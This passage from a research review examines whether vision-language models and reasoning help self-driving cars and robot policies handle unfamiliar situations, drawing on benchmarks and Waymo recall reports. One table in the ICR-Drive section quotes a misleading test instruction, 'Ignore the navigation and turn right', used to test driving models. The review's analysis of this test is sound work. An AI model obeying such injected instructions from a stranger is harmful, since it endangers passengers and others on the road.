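| SimLingo (language model) | One camera | 79% | 55% | 80.9 | 62.2 | 23.1% |
| TransFuser++ | Camera and lidar | 79% | 61% | 80.8 | 67.5 | 16.5% |
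| PlanT 2.0 | Exact object positions | 85% | 58% | 86.4 | 64.8 | 25.0% |
| PDMLite-F2D (hand-written rules) | Exact simulator data | 97% | 95% | 96.3 | 94.6 | 1.7% |

Across the seven learned models, the success rate fell by 22.8% on average and the harmonic mean by 16.3%. The rule-based driver in the last row lost almost nothing, but the researchers had extended its rules to cover the new scenes. Its score therefore proves that the scenes are solvable, but not that hand-written rules cope better with the unexpected.

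### When the right action is new

Performance falls most when the car has to do something it has rarely or never practised. Braking for a deer is the same manoeuvre as braking for a pedestrian, but stopping in front of a blocked road and waiting is new, because CARLA's training scenes only contain obstacles that a car can get past. Gerstenecker and colleagues found that the models mostly fell back on following the lane in these situations. A car could pass the robustness test without noticing the construction site beside its lane, much as a robot can pass a paraphrase test by ignoring its instructions.

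The most extreme scene was a wall across the road, in most cases printed with a life-size picture of a road. The four stronger models all dropped from a nearly perfect score to zero. SimLingo correctly identified a vehicle in the picture and planned a path along the pictured road. TransFuser++ hit the wall too, even though it also has lidar, a laser sensor that measures distances and so detects a flat surface whatever is printed on it.

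The models showed causal confusion in other scenes too, reacting to traffic cones and warning signs instead of the obstacle. TransFuser++ scored 33 at ordinary construction sites and zero once the researchers removed the main warning sign. PlanT 2.0 fell from 100 to zero when they removed the traffic cones but left the large warning sign. When large objects of an unfamiliar kind blocked the lane, the four models scored between 11 and 23, even though the objects were plainly visible in the camera images and lidar data.

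The 54% figure for behavioural scenes reflects both novelty and difficulty. For the blocked road, the wall, and the scene with pedestrians walking in the lane, the familiar route in each pair has no obstacle. Even a model that had practised waiting at blocked roads would probably do worse on one than on an open road. Each class also has only about six pairs, so a drop from 100 to zero may reflect only a handful of places.

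### Language models and perfect perception

If knowledge from web text and images helped with new scenes, Orion's and SimLingo's scores should have dropped less than the other models' scores. Orion's score dropped the least of all seven, but it started low, and Orion still scored worse on the new routes than any of the four stronger models. SimLingo's score dropped more than every other model's except PlanT 2.0's.

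The most informative comparison is between SimLingo and TransFuser++, which scored about the same on familiar routes. *BLUE* (Ling, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that both learned from the same rule-based expert and use a single camera. SimLingo adds a VLM, while TransFuser++ adds lidar. On the new routes, TransFuser++ scored five points higher. SimLingo did better at the altered construction sites, where it lost only a quarter of its score, so the VLM may have helped there. Two language models are too few for a firm conclusion, and the comparison does not separate the effect of the VLM from that of lidar, but these results show no sign of a general benefit from language pretraining.

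Language may have made SimLingo's driving worse in one scene. With pedestrians walking ahead in its lane, its score fell from 98.5 to 19.7, and it collided in 87% of runs. The text it produced often described a car or a cyclist that wasn't there. Gerstenecker and colleagues attribute this to overfitting to the language of the training data. The web contains many descriptions of people walking along roads, but the model wrote sentences like those in its driving data.

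Another possible explanation is that the models simply fail to detect what is in front of them. PlanT 2.0 offers a test of this because it gets the exact position of every object from the simulator instead of using cameras. It had the highest score of the learned models on familiar routes but the largest fall on new ones, and its score fell by 69.5% on completely blocked roads. Better perception alone would evidently not have prevented these failures. However, PlanT 2.0 receives a sparse list of objects, which omits much of what a VLM could read from the image, such as the words on a sign.

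### Changing the instruction

Driving models can also take language as instructions. *ICR-Drive* (Hamid, Cui and Liang, 2026) tested LMDrive and BEVDriver, two models that follow spoken-style directions in CARLA. It changed only the wording of the directions, with eight variants of each kind of rewording for every route, and kept the route, weather, traffic and random seed fixed. The table shows driving scores on a set of short routes and a set of longer, more complex ones.

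| Instruction | Example | LMDrive, short | BEVDriver, short | LMDrive, long | BEVDriver, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | "Proceed ahead and make a left turn" | 70 | 70 | 36 | 49 |
| Paraphrased | "Just up ahead, take a left" | 55 | 61 | 41 | 43 |
| Ambiguous | "Make a turn up ahead" | 55 | 60 | 29 | 31 |
| Misspelt or badly typed | "turm left at the junciton" | 56 | 70 | 45 | 43 |
| Misleading | "Ignore the navigation and turn right" | 37 | 38 | 31 | 35 |

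These models clearly use their instructions, unlike the robot policies that kept fetching the soup regardless of the instruction. This is probably because a junction looks the same whether the car is supposed to turn left or right, so the image alone couldn't determine the action during training.

The four kinds of change to the instructions measure different things. An ambiguous instruction leaves out which way to turn, and better language skills can't recover that information. A misleading instruction makes a model lose points for obeying, which is a fault if a stranger has gained access to the instruction channel but less clearly one if the passenger has changed their mind. Paraphrases and typing errors are better tests of how a model handles changes in wording, because they keep the meaning the same. They lowered LMDrive's score by about 15 points on the short routes but raised it on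 the long routes.

Misspelt instructions raised LMDrive's long-route score by 9 points, which Hamid and colleagues take as a sign that the model is unstable. The rise could also be partly chance, since their tables give averages without confidence intervals. When they repeated the experiment with instruction variants written by GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, misspelt instructions lowered the score by 5 points.

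The experiment also shows that the score for avoiding infractions can improve when a system drives worse, because a car that leaves its route early has fewer chances to break a rule. With ambiguous instructions on long routes, BEVDriver completed 32% of the distance instead of 60%, but its score for avoiding infractions rose from 0.82 to 0.95.

### Closed freeway lanes

Results from CARLA may not apply to Waymo's cars, because the cars use lidar and radar as well as cameras, and Waymo has far more driving data than any of these research teams. The best public evidence on how Waymo's cars fail comes from the recall reports that manufacturers file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator.

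NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers 3,871 cars with Waymo's fifth-generation driving system. On 11 April 2026, one of them drove past ramp-closure signs into a planned construction zone on a Phoenix freeway. Five more did the same on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced operational measures to improve the cars' awareness of closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between closure cones into freeway lanes with active construction.

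According to Waymo, the system failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. In the Phoenix cases, the cars did not recognise the signs, a failure that general knowledge about signs might prevent. With the second cause, a car can recognise that a lane is closed and still enter it because its planner rates something else on the road as more dangerous. Reading the sign better would then help only if it also changed that rating.

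The company began updating the software on 16 June and returned to freeways from 25 June. The update was meant to help the software recognise construction zones better, prioritise them over other hazards, and slow the car when it detects that it may be in one.

Waymo's cars had trouble with closed lanes again in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. In one case, three cars entered a closure on Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). A day later, another car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways, and Waymo then suspended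 freeway rides in its other markets. The department cited recurring incursions despite earlier corrective actions (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo has since recalled 4,488 cars over the closed-lane problem and was still working on a remedy at the end of November.

Outsiders can't tell whether Waymo's failure rate at closures went up or down after the June update, because they don't know how many closures its cars handled correctly. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) reports that the company also expanded its Californian service area in August, so its cars may have been passing more closures than before. The update may have covered little beyond the conditions its developers already knew about, as the retraining in LIBERO-Plus did, but the failures since then don't establish this.

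### Water, hand signals and dark traffic lights

The flooded-road recall is a clearer example of a car that detected a hazard and did the wrong thing. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes an empty Waymo car that came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road on 20 April 2026. The car detected water that might be too deep to cross, but it slowed down and carried on, which would be a sensible reaction to a puddle. Waymo recalled 3,791 cars, and its interim remedy was to use weather restrictions and map changes to keep them away from such roads when flooding was likely. These measures make the cars safer but don't improve how they respond to a flooded road when they reach one.

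In another case, a Waymo car followed an officer's directions at a junction, then something blocked its view of the officer and there was a collision. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo finished updating its software for such situations on 6 November. The same article describes a federal inquiry into Waymo cars that passed stopped school buses. Waymo had released a software update for this in late 2025, but most of the violations happened after the company said the fix was in place.

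During the San Francisco power cut of 20 December 2025, Waymo cars stopped when they should have kept moving. The power cut affected up to 130,000 customers and put traffic lights out of action, and Fortune (2025) reports that cars froze in the middle of rides across the city. The cars had encountered dark traffic lights before, but not so many at once. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that they treat a dark light as a four-way stop, sometimes after requesting confirmation from a human, and that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. The confirmation requests overwhelmed Waymo's capacity to answer them, according to Smart Cities Dive, and the company responded with a fleet-wide update that gives the cars information about regional power cuts.

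### Safer on average

Waymo's overall safety record is good. Potter reports that, by the company's count, its driverless cars have 82% fewer injury crashes and 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. The cars had covered 200 million driverless miles by August 2026, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). An analysis of federal data in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling.

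These figures are compatible with repeated failure at closed ramps, because an average over all miles gives very little weight to a rare setting. Suppose that one mile in 100,000 runs through a construction closure, and that human drivers crash equally often per mile everywhere. If Waymo's cars crashed at 100 times the human rate inside closures and at 18% of it elsewhere, their overall rate relative to humans would be

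0.99999 × 0.18 + 0.00001 × 100 ≈ 0.181.

The headline would change from 82% fewer crashes to 81.9% fewer.

The real effect on a count of injury crashes is even smaller. Waymo says that the closed-lane incidents of the autumn caused no collisions or injuries, so they would add nothing to that count. They were still dangerous, because people may be working in a closed lane, and a car that drives through at speed avoids hitting anyone only by luck.

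A fleet can have little evidence about its safety in a rare setting, even if it has driven enough miles without a crash to show that it is safe overall. On the same assumption, 200 million miles include just 2,000 miles of closures. If no crash occurs in n miles, a standard rule of thumb puts the upper limit on the crash rate, with 95% confidence, at about 3/n. For 2,000 miles, that limit is about one crash per 670 miles, which would be far too high for any driver.

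Freeways are also under-represented in the average. Waymo had driven more than 170 million miles without a human driver by the end of 2025, but its robotaxi service on California's freeways only began that November. The average also covers only the conditions in which Waymo chooses to operate, so when the company withdraws its cars from flood-prone roads or freeways, its future statistics exclude those conditions.

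None of this undermines the claim that Waymo's cars have prevented many injuries. Most injuries happen in common situations, so a system that handles those very well will do well on average, and a passenger deciding whether to take a ride should care about the average. But nearly all the miles in that average are familiar ones, so it doesn't show how well the system generalises.

### One mistake, many cars

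Of the 13 incidents in April and May, 12 happened on two days. Cars with the same software, sensors and maps are likely to misread the same scene in the same way. Human drivers also make mistakes at closures, but their mistakes are largely independent, because one driver is tired, for example, and another is looking at a phone.

Suppose 100 cars pass each of 100 road closures, and each car has a 1% chance of making a mistake. If the mistakes are independent, most closures will have none, one or two. If the cars behave identically, on average 99 closures will have no mistakes and one will have 100. The expected total is the same in both cases, but the second is far more dangerous for the road crew at the closure where every car fails. Real fleets are somewhere in between, because cars arrive at different angles and in different traffic. NHTSA's report doesn't include how many cars passed the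 same closures without trouble, so the strength of the correlation is unknown.

Shared software also allows a fix to reach every car quickly. Once Waymo had a remedy in June, it took two weeks to install it on every car in driverless use, which is faster than a city could retrain all its human drivers. This advantage depends on the first few failures being mild enough to learn from, and on someone noticing them before the next night's closures.

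The power cut shows another way for failures to spread. About 1,000 Waymo cars were operating in San Francisco at the time, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). A request for human confirmation is easy to handle when it comes from one car, but the blackout gave a large part of the fleet a reason to send one at the same time. Cars that stopped to wait then became obstacles. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out in its analysis of the jams that some robotaxis were blocking others, so clearing the streets could require moving cars in a particular order. Axios adds that in an earthquake or a large fire, hundreds of stalled cars could block the emergency services. A test that puts one car in one new scene, as Fail2Drive does, can't reveal this kind of failure.

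### The vision-language model in Waymo's system

Waymo's driving system includes a component intended for rare situations. *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (Waymo, 2025) describes a "Waymo Foundation Model" with two parts that work side by side. A sensor fusion encoder combines camera, lidar and radar data over time and supports fast reactions. A "Driving VLM" (vision-language model) uses camera data for what the company calls complex semantic reasoning. Waymo trained the VLM using Gemini, Google's general-purpose model, and fine-tuned it on Waymo's driving data, so that it can draw on Gemini's world knowledge in rare and novel scenes.

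Both parts feed a third, the world decoder, which predicts what other road users will do and generates the car's trajectory. A diagram in Waymo's slides from 2026 shows text prompts and the car's own history among the model's inputs, and written rationales among the VLM's outputs. The design therefore includes reasoning, multimodal input and some use of the past, the three ingredients whose value this report examines. In August, Waymo (2026) again described VLMs as the slow, deliberative part of the system, used for complex, rare situations.

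The VLM doesn't drive the car by itself, though Waymo has explored that option in research. In *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving*, Vanhoucke presents EMMA, a Gemini-based model that takes camera images, a route command and the car's past motion, and outputs the points the car should drive through. Waymo argues against relying on a single model of this sort for its commercial service. Srikanth Thirumalai, who heads its onboard software, told Axios that even the best models still hallucinate, and that a car on the road can't retry.

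The incidents show that a system designed along these lines can drive past ramp-closure signs, and can keep entering closed lanes after a targeted fix. This is evidence against any claim that adding a VLM is enough to solve the long tail. It is much weaker evidence about the VLM itself, because the recall reports treat the driving system as a single component. The VLM may have missed the sign, read it correctly but had too little influence on the trajectory, or been too slow for freeway speeds. It may also not have been running on those cars, since a published description of a design doesn't establish which version a recalled car was using. Of these explanations, too little influence on the trajectory best fits the second of Waymo's two causes, the misplaced priority, but a fault in the world decoder would fit equally well.

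The incidents also don't show that the VLM is useless, because recalls record failures and leave out the times a car reads an odd sign correctly and takes the next exit. To measure what the VLM contributes, Waymo would have to replay the same closures in its simulator with and without the VLM's output, and count how often the car enters the closed lane.

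## Whether knowledge learned from images and text reaches the controls

Robot researchers can train the same policy with and without image-text data and test both versions in unfamiliar conditions, a comparison that is missing for Waymo's cars. Such tests bear on the argument's first premise, that pretraining provides knowledge that driving and robot data lack. A VLM usually has the relevant knowledge and can, for example, explain a ramp-closure sign, but it is much less certain that this knowledge affects the steering.

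### Two meanings of "multimodal"

A model may count as multimodal because it has several sensors. Hu and colleagues list camera images, lidar points, language and the vehicle's own state among the inputs of driving VLAs. Extra sensors could help with visual shifts, because low sun that dazzles a camera doesn't affect lidar, and radar works in fog. But they can't help a car work out what a sign means, and they don't help a policy that hasn't learned to act on their data, as when TransFuser++ hit the printed wall despite its lidar.

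"Multimodal" can also refer to joint training on images, text and actions. This could help with semantic shifts, such as an indirectly worded instruction, and with recognising objects that no robot has handled. It is less likely to help with a purely behavioural shift, such as a carrot that is heavier than it looks, because web pages contain little data on grip forces or joint angles. The first premise depends on joint training, and adding more sensors wouldn't make it true.

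### From web text to motor commands

The idea goes back to RT-2, a Google robot model from 2023. *From Intention to Execution* (Fang, Zhang et al., 2025) describes how RT-2's developers further trained existing VLMs on a mixture of image-text data and robot data, with robot actions written as tokens. To turn actions into tokens, developers divide the range of each movement into bins and assign a token to each bin. The model then uses the same weights to answer questions about pictures and to move the arm. A network that has learned from the web what a ramekin looks like might therefore reach for one, even if its robot data contain no ramekins.

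Co-training means continuing to mix image-text examples into the robot data. RT-2's format is slow because the model has to produce action tokens one after another. *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (Driess, Springenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that π0-FAST, which works this way, needs about 750 milliseconds to plan one second of motion. Most developers have therefore added a separate action expert, which is faster and more precise but starts with random weights.

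### How training on actions erodes a VLM

Training adjusts each weight according to its gradient, which measures how a small change in that weight would change the error. If the training data contain only robot actions, the error doesn't rise when the network loses its ability to describe pictures, and its weights drift. A new action expert may make this worse, because its first outputs are close to random and the gradients from its errors pass back into the VLM and change weights that worked well.

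In *A Systematic Study of Data Modalities and Strategies for Co-training* (2026), Lin, Arora and colleagues at the Toyota Research Institute removed the VLMs from their trained robot policies and gave them standard image-and-text tests. After training on robot actions alone, the VLM had lost all ability to generate language, but with co-training it kept or improved on its original scores.

The obvious protection is to freeze the VLM and train only the action expert. Driess and colleagues, at Physical Intelligence, tried this and got a success rate of 0%, which they attribute to the lack of robot data in the VLM's pretraining. Their alternative, knowledge insulation, trains the two parts on different signals. The total loss is

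L = L_tokens + α · L_actions,

where L_tokens is the VLM's error in predicting text and tokenised actions, L_actions is the action expert's error in predicting continuous motion, and α is a weighting factor. A "stop-gradient" operation keeps L_actions from changing the VLM's weights. The VLM still learns about robots through the action tokens, which the robot doesn't need to generate when it acts. Without those tokens, blocking the gradient would amount to freezing the VLM as far as robot control is concerned.

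In one trial, the team told a robot to put a spoon in a bin. π0, trained without insulation, picked up a piece of trash instead, while the insulated model moved the spoon. π0 also needed 7.5 times as many training steps to clear tables about as well. The advantage was less clear on the DROID tasks, where the insulated model scored 0.55 ± 0.09 and π0 scored 0.49 ± 0.09.

Co-training on image-text data also offers protection. When Driess and colleagues used it without blocking gradients, the model often followed instructions well too. Co-training mattered most when a mobile robot had to put unseen objects in a drawer. Even the insulated model sometimes failed to follow instructions, probably because of correlations in the robot data. Such correlations would also explain the soup-fetching policies in LIBERO-Plus. Physical Intelligence has kept the insulation technique for its later model π0.6,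 according to *Are Foundation Models the Route to Full-Stack Transfer in Robotics?* (2026), and the survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes it as a refinement that applies across several designs.

### Reaching for the right object and dropping it

A success rate doesn't show whether a robot failed because it misunderstood the request or because it understood but fumbled the movement. Fang and colleagues built INT-ACT, a set of 50 simulated tasks in 10 subcategories, to separate the two. The tasks vary the objects, the wording and the clutter around the target. A policy gets credit for correct intention if its gripper comes within a small radius of the right object at any moment. The researchers score grasping and completion separately. They ran every task 72 times per model.

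| Model | Approached the right object | Grasped it | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0, fine-tuned from its released version | 84.5% | 54.4% | 30.4% |
| π0, given robot data from Bridge V2 only | 89.5% | 66.7% | 48.9% |
| Magma | 85.4% | 46.5% | 21.6% |
| SpatialVLA | 69.6% | 41.3% | 21.5% |
| Octo Base (no VLM) | 41.5% | 14.1% | 2.4% |

The four models built on VLMs approached the right object far more often than Octo, which suggests that pretraining helps a policy choose its target. They often failed to complete the task even so, and Fang and colleagues call this shortfall an intention-action gap. Novelty isn't the main cause. On the original tasks, which were familiar, the fine-tuned π0 approached the right object in 99% of trials but completed the task in only 47.6%. The π0 trained on Bridge V2 alone did better when both objects were unseen (75.7%) than on the original tasks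 (68.1%). An object's shape seems to matter more than whether it appeared in the training data. A Coke can, which was absent from the data, was generally easier to grasp than a carrot, which was common there.

The intention score is also lenient. In the simplest scenes, the only objects are the one to move and its destination, so a policy can approach the right one without understanding much. A harder test combined an indirect instruction with distracting objects. When asked for the rabbit's favourite vegetable with a toy rabbit on the table, several models went for the wrong object much more often. On such tasks, the fine-tuned π0 had an intention score of 38.9% and a completion rate of 10.6%. Its VLM, PaliGemma, had shown considerable understanding of such instructions in a question-and-answer test before any robot training, so much of that understanding was either lost or no longer influenced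 the arm's movements.

Adding reworded instructions to the training data only partly fixed the problem. With unfamiliar verbs, the retrained π0 approached the right object as often as before, 98.6% of the time, but its completion rate still fell from 56.6% to 45.1%. Changing only the destination could shift the rate of successful grasps by up to 40 percentage points, even though the object to be grasped was the same. The details of a movement in these policies apparently depend on parts of the instruction that should not affect it.

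### Which extra data help

INT-ACT compares finished models that differ in many ways at once. Lin and colleagues instead varied the training data, in the largest controlled study of co-training so far. They trained 89 policies of the same basic design on combinations of about 4,000 hours of robot and human manipulation data and 50 million image-text samples. The core data were 523 hours of demonstrations on the target robots. They added five other types of data and used one of them, human video, in two ways. They ran 58,000 simulated and 2,835 real trials and corrected for the number of comparisons.

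| Data added | Effect in changed conditions |
|---|---|
| Public image-text data on locating objects and spatial relations | Better with altered scenes, unseen tasks and instructions |
| Written descriptions of the robot's movements | Better on all three, especially when a VLM wrote the descriptions |
| Demonstrations from other kinds of robot | Better on all three |
| Human videos with written descriptions | Better on all three |
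| Human videos converted into abstract action codes | Helped only when robot data were scarce |
| The robot's own actions as discrete tokens | No significant benefit, and one format did worse on unseen tasks |

None of the additions significantly changed performance on familiar tasks in familiar conditions. A test like LIBERO could therefore miss the benefit entirely.

The most useful additions all contained varied language. Image-text data and described human videos helped especially with unseen objects, and they worked best when they stayed in the mixture until the end of training. Descriptions of the robot's own movements helped only in an early phase, probably because they add words to demonstrations that the policy is trained on anyway. The researchers settled on nine parts robot data to one part image-text data because a larger share of image-text data made the policy worse at familiar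 tasks.

The gains added up when Lin and colleagues combined the useful types of data. The final policy succeeded in 72.6% of simulated trials on unseen tasks, and real robots completed an average of 69.4% of the steps in instruction-following tests. The team reports these as improvements of 36.4% and 45.3% over the policy without co-training. The unseen tasks, such as telling fruit from vegetables, involved familiar objects and surroundings, so they mostly tested whether the policy could recombine or reinterpret what it knew. Because the researchers changed the data but not the design, this is the best evidence that image-text knowledge can improve a robot's actions.

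The finding on action tokens may not contradict Driess and colleagues, who rely on them, because the two teams used the tokens for different purposes. Driess and colleagues blocked the action expert's gradients from reaching the VLM, so the tokens were its only source of information about movement. In the Toyota policies, those gradients already reached the VLM, and the tokens added to that signal. Lin and colleagues suspect that such detailed tokens push a VLM towards exact movements at the expense of more general features.

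### A robot in an unfamiliar home

Physical Intelligence tested co-training outside the laboratory. *π0.5* (2025) describes a two-armed wheeled robot that put dishes in sinks, clothes in laundry baskets and items in drawers in three real homes that were not in its training data. Many of the tasks took two to five minutes. The policy was trained on about 400 hours of data from mobile robots in about 100 homes, along with data from other robots, labelled subtasks, and captions, questions and object locations from the web.

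In mock homes, a version trained in 104 locations did about as well as one that had also trained in the test homes. Versions trained on mobile-robot data alone, without the other data, did much worse, even when the mobile-robot data came from the test homes.

Removing the web data made no statistically significant difference to the overall scores, whereas removing the data from other robots clearly lowered them. Ten trials per task may have been too few to detect a moderate effect. But without web data, the robot was significantly worse at following instructions about unseen categories of object and at choosing the next subtask. Web data seems to help a robot decide what to do, while data from other robots seems to help it both decide and act. The remaining failures are consistent with this. They included unfamiliar drawer handles and cabinets that were physically hard to open, along with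 a few poor decisions, such as repeatedly opening and closing a drawer.

### When better answers make worse robots

Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) found in *RoboAlign* that a VLM that answers questions about physical tasks more accurately often doesn't make a better robot policy, though it should if understanding is what a policy gains from its VLM. They built policies on several VLMs whose developers had tuned them for such questions, and compared them with one built on the original VLM. Most were no better on LIBERO, and many were worse. RoboBrain 2.0 had the highest question-answering scores of the specialised models but produced the worst policy.

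The team then tuned a VLM in several ways, froze it, and trained a new action expert on top. CALVIN, the second benchmark in the table, is a simulator in which the policy is trained in three environments and tested in a fourth. The score is the average number of tasks, out of five, that the policy completes in a row.

| Further training of the VLM | LIBERO | CALVIN |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.9% | 2.16 |
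| Questions and answers in language | 79.6% | 2.32 |
| Robot action tokens | 81.5% | 1.26 |
| Both | 78.7% | 1.89 |
| Both, then rewards for accurate actions | 86.8% | 2.57 |

Language training helped modestly here, so the evidence against it is mixed. Action tokens raised the score on LIBERO, where the test resembles the training data, but nearly halved it in CALVIN's unfamiliar environment, as one would expect if training on actions erodes general knowledge. A developer who looked only at LIBERO would have chosen the version that generalised worst.

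*RoboAlign* addresses this problem by rewarding the VLM for accurate actions. The VLM writes its reasoning and then a sequence of action tokens, and the accuracy reward is the share of the recorded sequence that it reproduces before its first mistake. If the recording has 40 tokens and the first mistake comes after 10, the accuracy reward is 0.25. The full reward is the average of this and a score of 0 or 1 for correct formatting. This training stage used 12,800 examples, compared with 2.28 million in the stage before. On a real robot arm, it raised the average success rate from 55.2% to 66.7%.

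Rewarding outputs other than motor commands worked nearly as well on LIBERO. The average rose to 83.6% when Kim and colleagues rewarded correct descriptions of the next action in words, and to 85.1% when they rewarded a correctly predicted path of the gripper through the image. Rewarding motor commands scored 1.7 points higher than the second method, but with 2,000 trials each, that difference could be due to chance. The results therefore support rewarding correct outputs of some kind more strongly than rewarding motor commands in particular.

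These results are compatible with the benefits that Lin and colleagues found. Lin's team at Toyota kept training the VLM on robot data and image-text data together, whereas Kim and colleagues froze it before training the action expert. A VLM can encode where the cup is in a form that a new action expert can't easily use.

### Driving models that answer without looking

Much of the evidence for driving concerns VLMs that answer questions about a scene but don't control the car. *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2025) introduced DriveBench, a set of 20,498 questions, and used it to test 12 VLMs on clear, degraded and completely black images. GPT-4o correctly answered 59.0% of multiple-choice questions about the movement of other road users with the images and 59.5% without them. On open-ended questions, it kept about 95% of its score without the images.

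A model can get such a score without any knowledge of the scene. The questions say which camera an object appears in and where it is in the picture, which is often enough for a guess. In the dataset from which Xie and colleagues drew their questions, "going straight" was the right answer to 78.6% of questions about the car's own future movement. They rebalanced the options, but an open-ended answer could still earn credit for vague advice to keep a safe distance. Unlike GPT-4o, the largest version of Qwen2-VL did much worse without images, falling from 60.0% to 23.5% on the multiple-choice questions about movement.

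Newer models still have this problem. *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?* (2026) reports that six open VLMs relied strongly on language patterns and made confident decisions without an image. In *GeoDrive-Bench* (2026), which tests knowledge of regional driving conditions, three stronger models lost 11 to 17 points when the researchers removed the image but only 1 to 4 when they blurred it. These models do use the image, but mostly its coarse structure, which may not include a closure sign.

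VLMs can answer driving questions without seeing the images partly because of how the tests are designed. *Reducing Text Bias in Synthetically Generated MCQAs for VLMs in Autonomous Driving* (Kulgod, Ye et al., 2026), from the robotaxi company Zoox, found that a VLM trained on computer-generated questions scored 66.9% above random guessing without any images. Removing the clues in the wording reduced this to 2.9%. Models may also guess because the test doesn't let them abstain. When *Benchmarking Evidence Sufficiency in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) gave Gemma-4-12B that option, the model abstained on 2,884 of 2,991 questions with missing images.

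The same shortcut can affect planning. *Locating and Repairing Domain Shift in VLM Trajectory Planning* (2026) explains that if a planner receives its speed and the distance to the car ahead as text, and those numbers are enough to predict the recorded path, it learns to ignore the image. The paper proposes removing the numbers and giving the planner three consecutive camera frames, from which it must infer the motion.

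*Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (2026) measured how much a driving VLA that writes out its reasoning depends on the record of the car's own recent motion. On 120 clips of rare events, such as work zones and dense pedestrian traffic, removing that record changed the planned progress along the road about 12 times as much as blanking the cameras did. Some of this dependence is reasonable, because a car's current speed is the best single guide to its speed a moment later. But a car can learn only from its sensors that it has to brake for a closed lane, and the images had little influence on this model's planned speed. They influenced its steering considerably more.

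Some evidence suggests that general pretraining can improve a planned path. *VLG-Drive* (2026) describes a planner that combines a VLM with a model of three-dimensional geometry and keeps both frozen. Freezing failed for Physical Intelligence's robots, perhaps because folding a shirt demands more of the frozen features than planning a path does. In a test where the car starts away from the recorded path, the planner scored 31.8, about three points more than the best earlier system, DVGT-2, which plans from geometry alone. It did slightly worse than DVGT-2 from ordinary starting positions. A gain only under shift is expected from the first premise and matches the pattern in the Toyota study. However, the two planners also differ in their geometry models and training, so the gain may not come from the VLM.

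## Whether reasoning before acting helps in new situations

A policy may have the knowledge it needs in a new situation but fail to use it, as π0 often did when asked for the rabbit's favourite vegetable. The argument's second premise is that a reasoning step can apply such knowledge.

The idea of reasoning before acting comes from language models, which often answer hard questions better if they write out intermediate steps first. *Alpamayo-R1* cites OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 as examples. But the benefit may not carry over to robots and cars, because a robot has to produce a movement rather than a sentence, and a car can't spend half a minute reasoning before it acts.

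### Four designs

The oldest design puts a written plan before the action. Zawalski and colleagues introduced it for robots in 2024 as embodied chain of thought. Their policy generates text about the task, the scene and the next movement, and then generates the action as further tokens. *Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* (2026) gives a typical trace for a robot that has to turn on a stove and put a moka pot on it. The trace states the goal, gives the image coordinates of the stove, the pot and a frying pan, and lists six steps, from approaching the stove knob to putting down the pot. It marks the first step as the current one because the gripper is still open and nothing has happened yet. It also gives the next movement, "move left 4 cm, keep gripper open", and a row of points for the gripper to follow in the image. The network computes the action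 from the images and the whole trace.

*Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), the report on a Google DeepMind VLA, describes much shorter thoughts that name the next small movement. In one example, with a yellow tennis ball on the table, the model writes that it should next pick up the ball with the left hand, moving the left arm forward. The model writes a new thought after the arm moves. Once the ball is in the hand, the thought changes to putting it in a white bag, so the model has in effect checked that the grasp succeeded. A separate model can plan the whole task and pass the VLA one instruction at a time.

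Latent reasoning replaces the text with vectors, which are lists of numbers that the network passes on to itself. *More Than Picturing the Future* (Zhang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) proposes a model that would produce 17 vectors for the moka-pot task. Five stand for the current subtask, the reason for it, the movement, the reason for the movement, and the plan. The other twelve predict four moments in the near future. Each moment gets one vector for the whole scene, one for the area around the pot and the stove, and one for the robot's position. That area shrinks as the pot approaches the stove, so the vectors trace the movement. Some other latent models run the same layers several times before acting.

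*Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought* introduces ERVLA, a model that trains on reasoning traces but acts without generating them. Some of its training examples include the full moka-pot trace and others leave it blank, but the model has to produce the right movement in both cases. When the robot acts, ERVLA receives the images and the instruction and directly outputs the leftward movement. The traces have still shaped its weights, because learning to write down where the pot is requires the network to learn to find it.

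A reasoning model could do better in a new situation for at least three reasons. Deliberating at the moment of acting may help. Training on reasoning traces may teach the network which parts of a scene matter. Or the model may have been trained on more data, or have more parameters, than the model it was compared with.

### Reasoning as a training signal

Researchers at Tsinghua University, Xiaomi Robotics and several other institutions built ERVLA and added automatically generated reasoning traces to nearly 979,000 existing robot recordings, totalling about 2,600 hours. They also used the VLABench simulator to test which parts of a trace are useful. VLABench has one set of familiar tasks and four sets that introduce new object categories, new textures, less direct instructions, or a need for common sense. Without a trace, their test policy succeeded in 19.0% of trials. The table shows how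 the success rate changed when the policy learned to write different parts of a trace before acting.

| Content of the trace | Change in success rate, in points |
|---|---|
| Goal only | −1.2 |
| List of steps only | −0.8 |
| Current step only | −0.6 |
| Reason for the current step only | −1.0 |
| Boxes around objects only | −1.4 |
| Next movement in words only | +4.1 |
| Gripper's path through the image only | +4.8 |
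| Next movement and reason | +5.2 |
| Everything | +8.2 |

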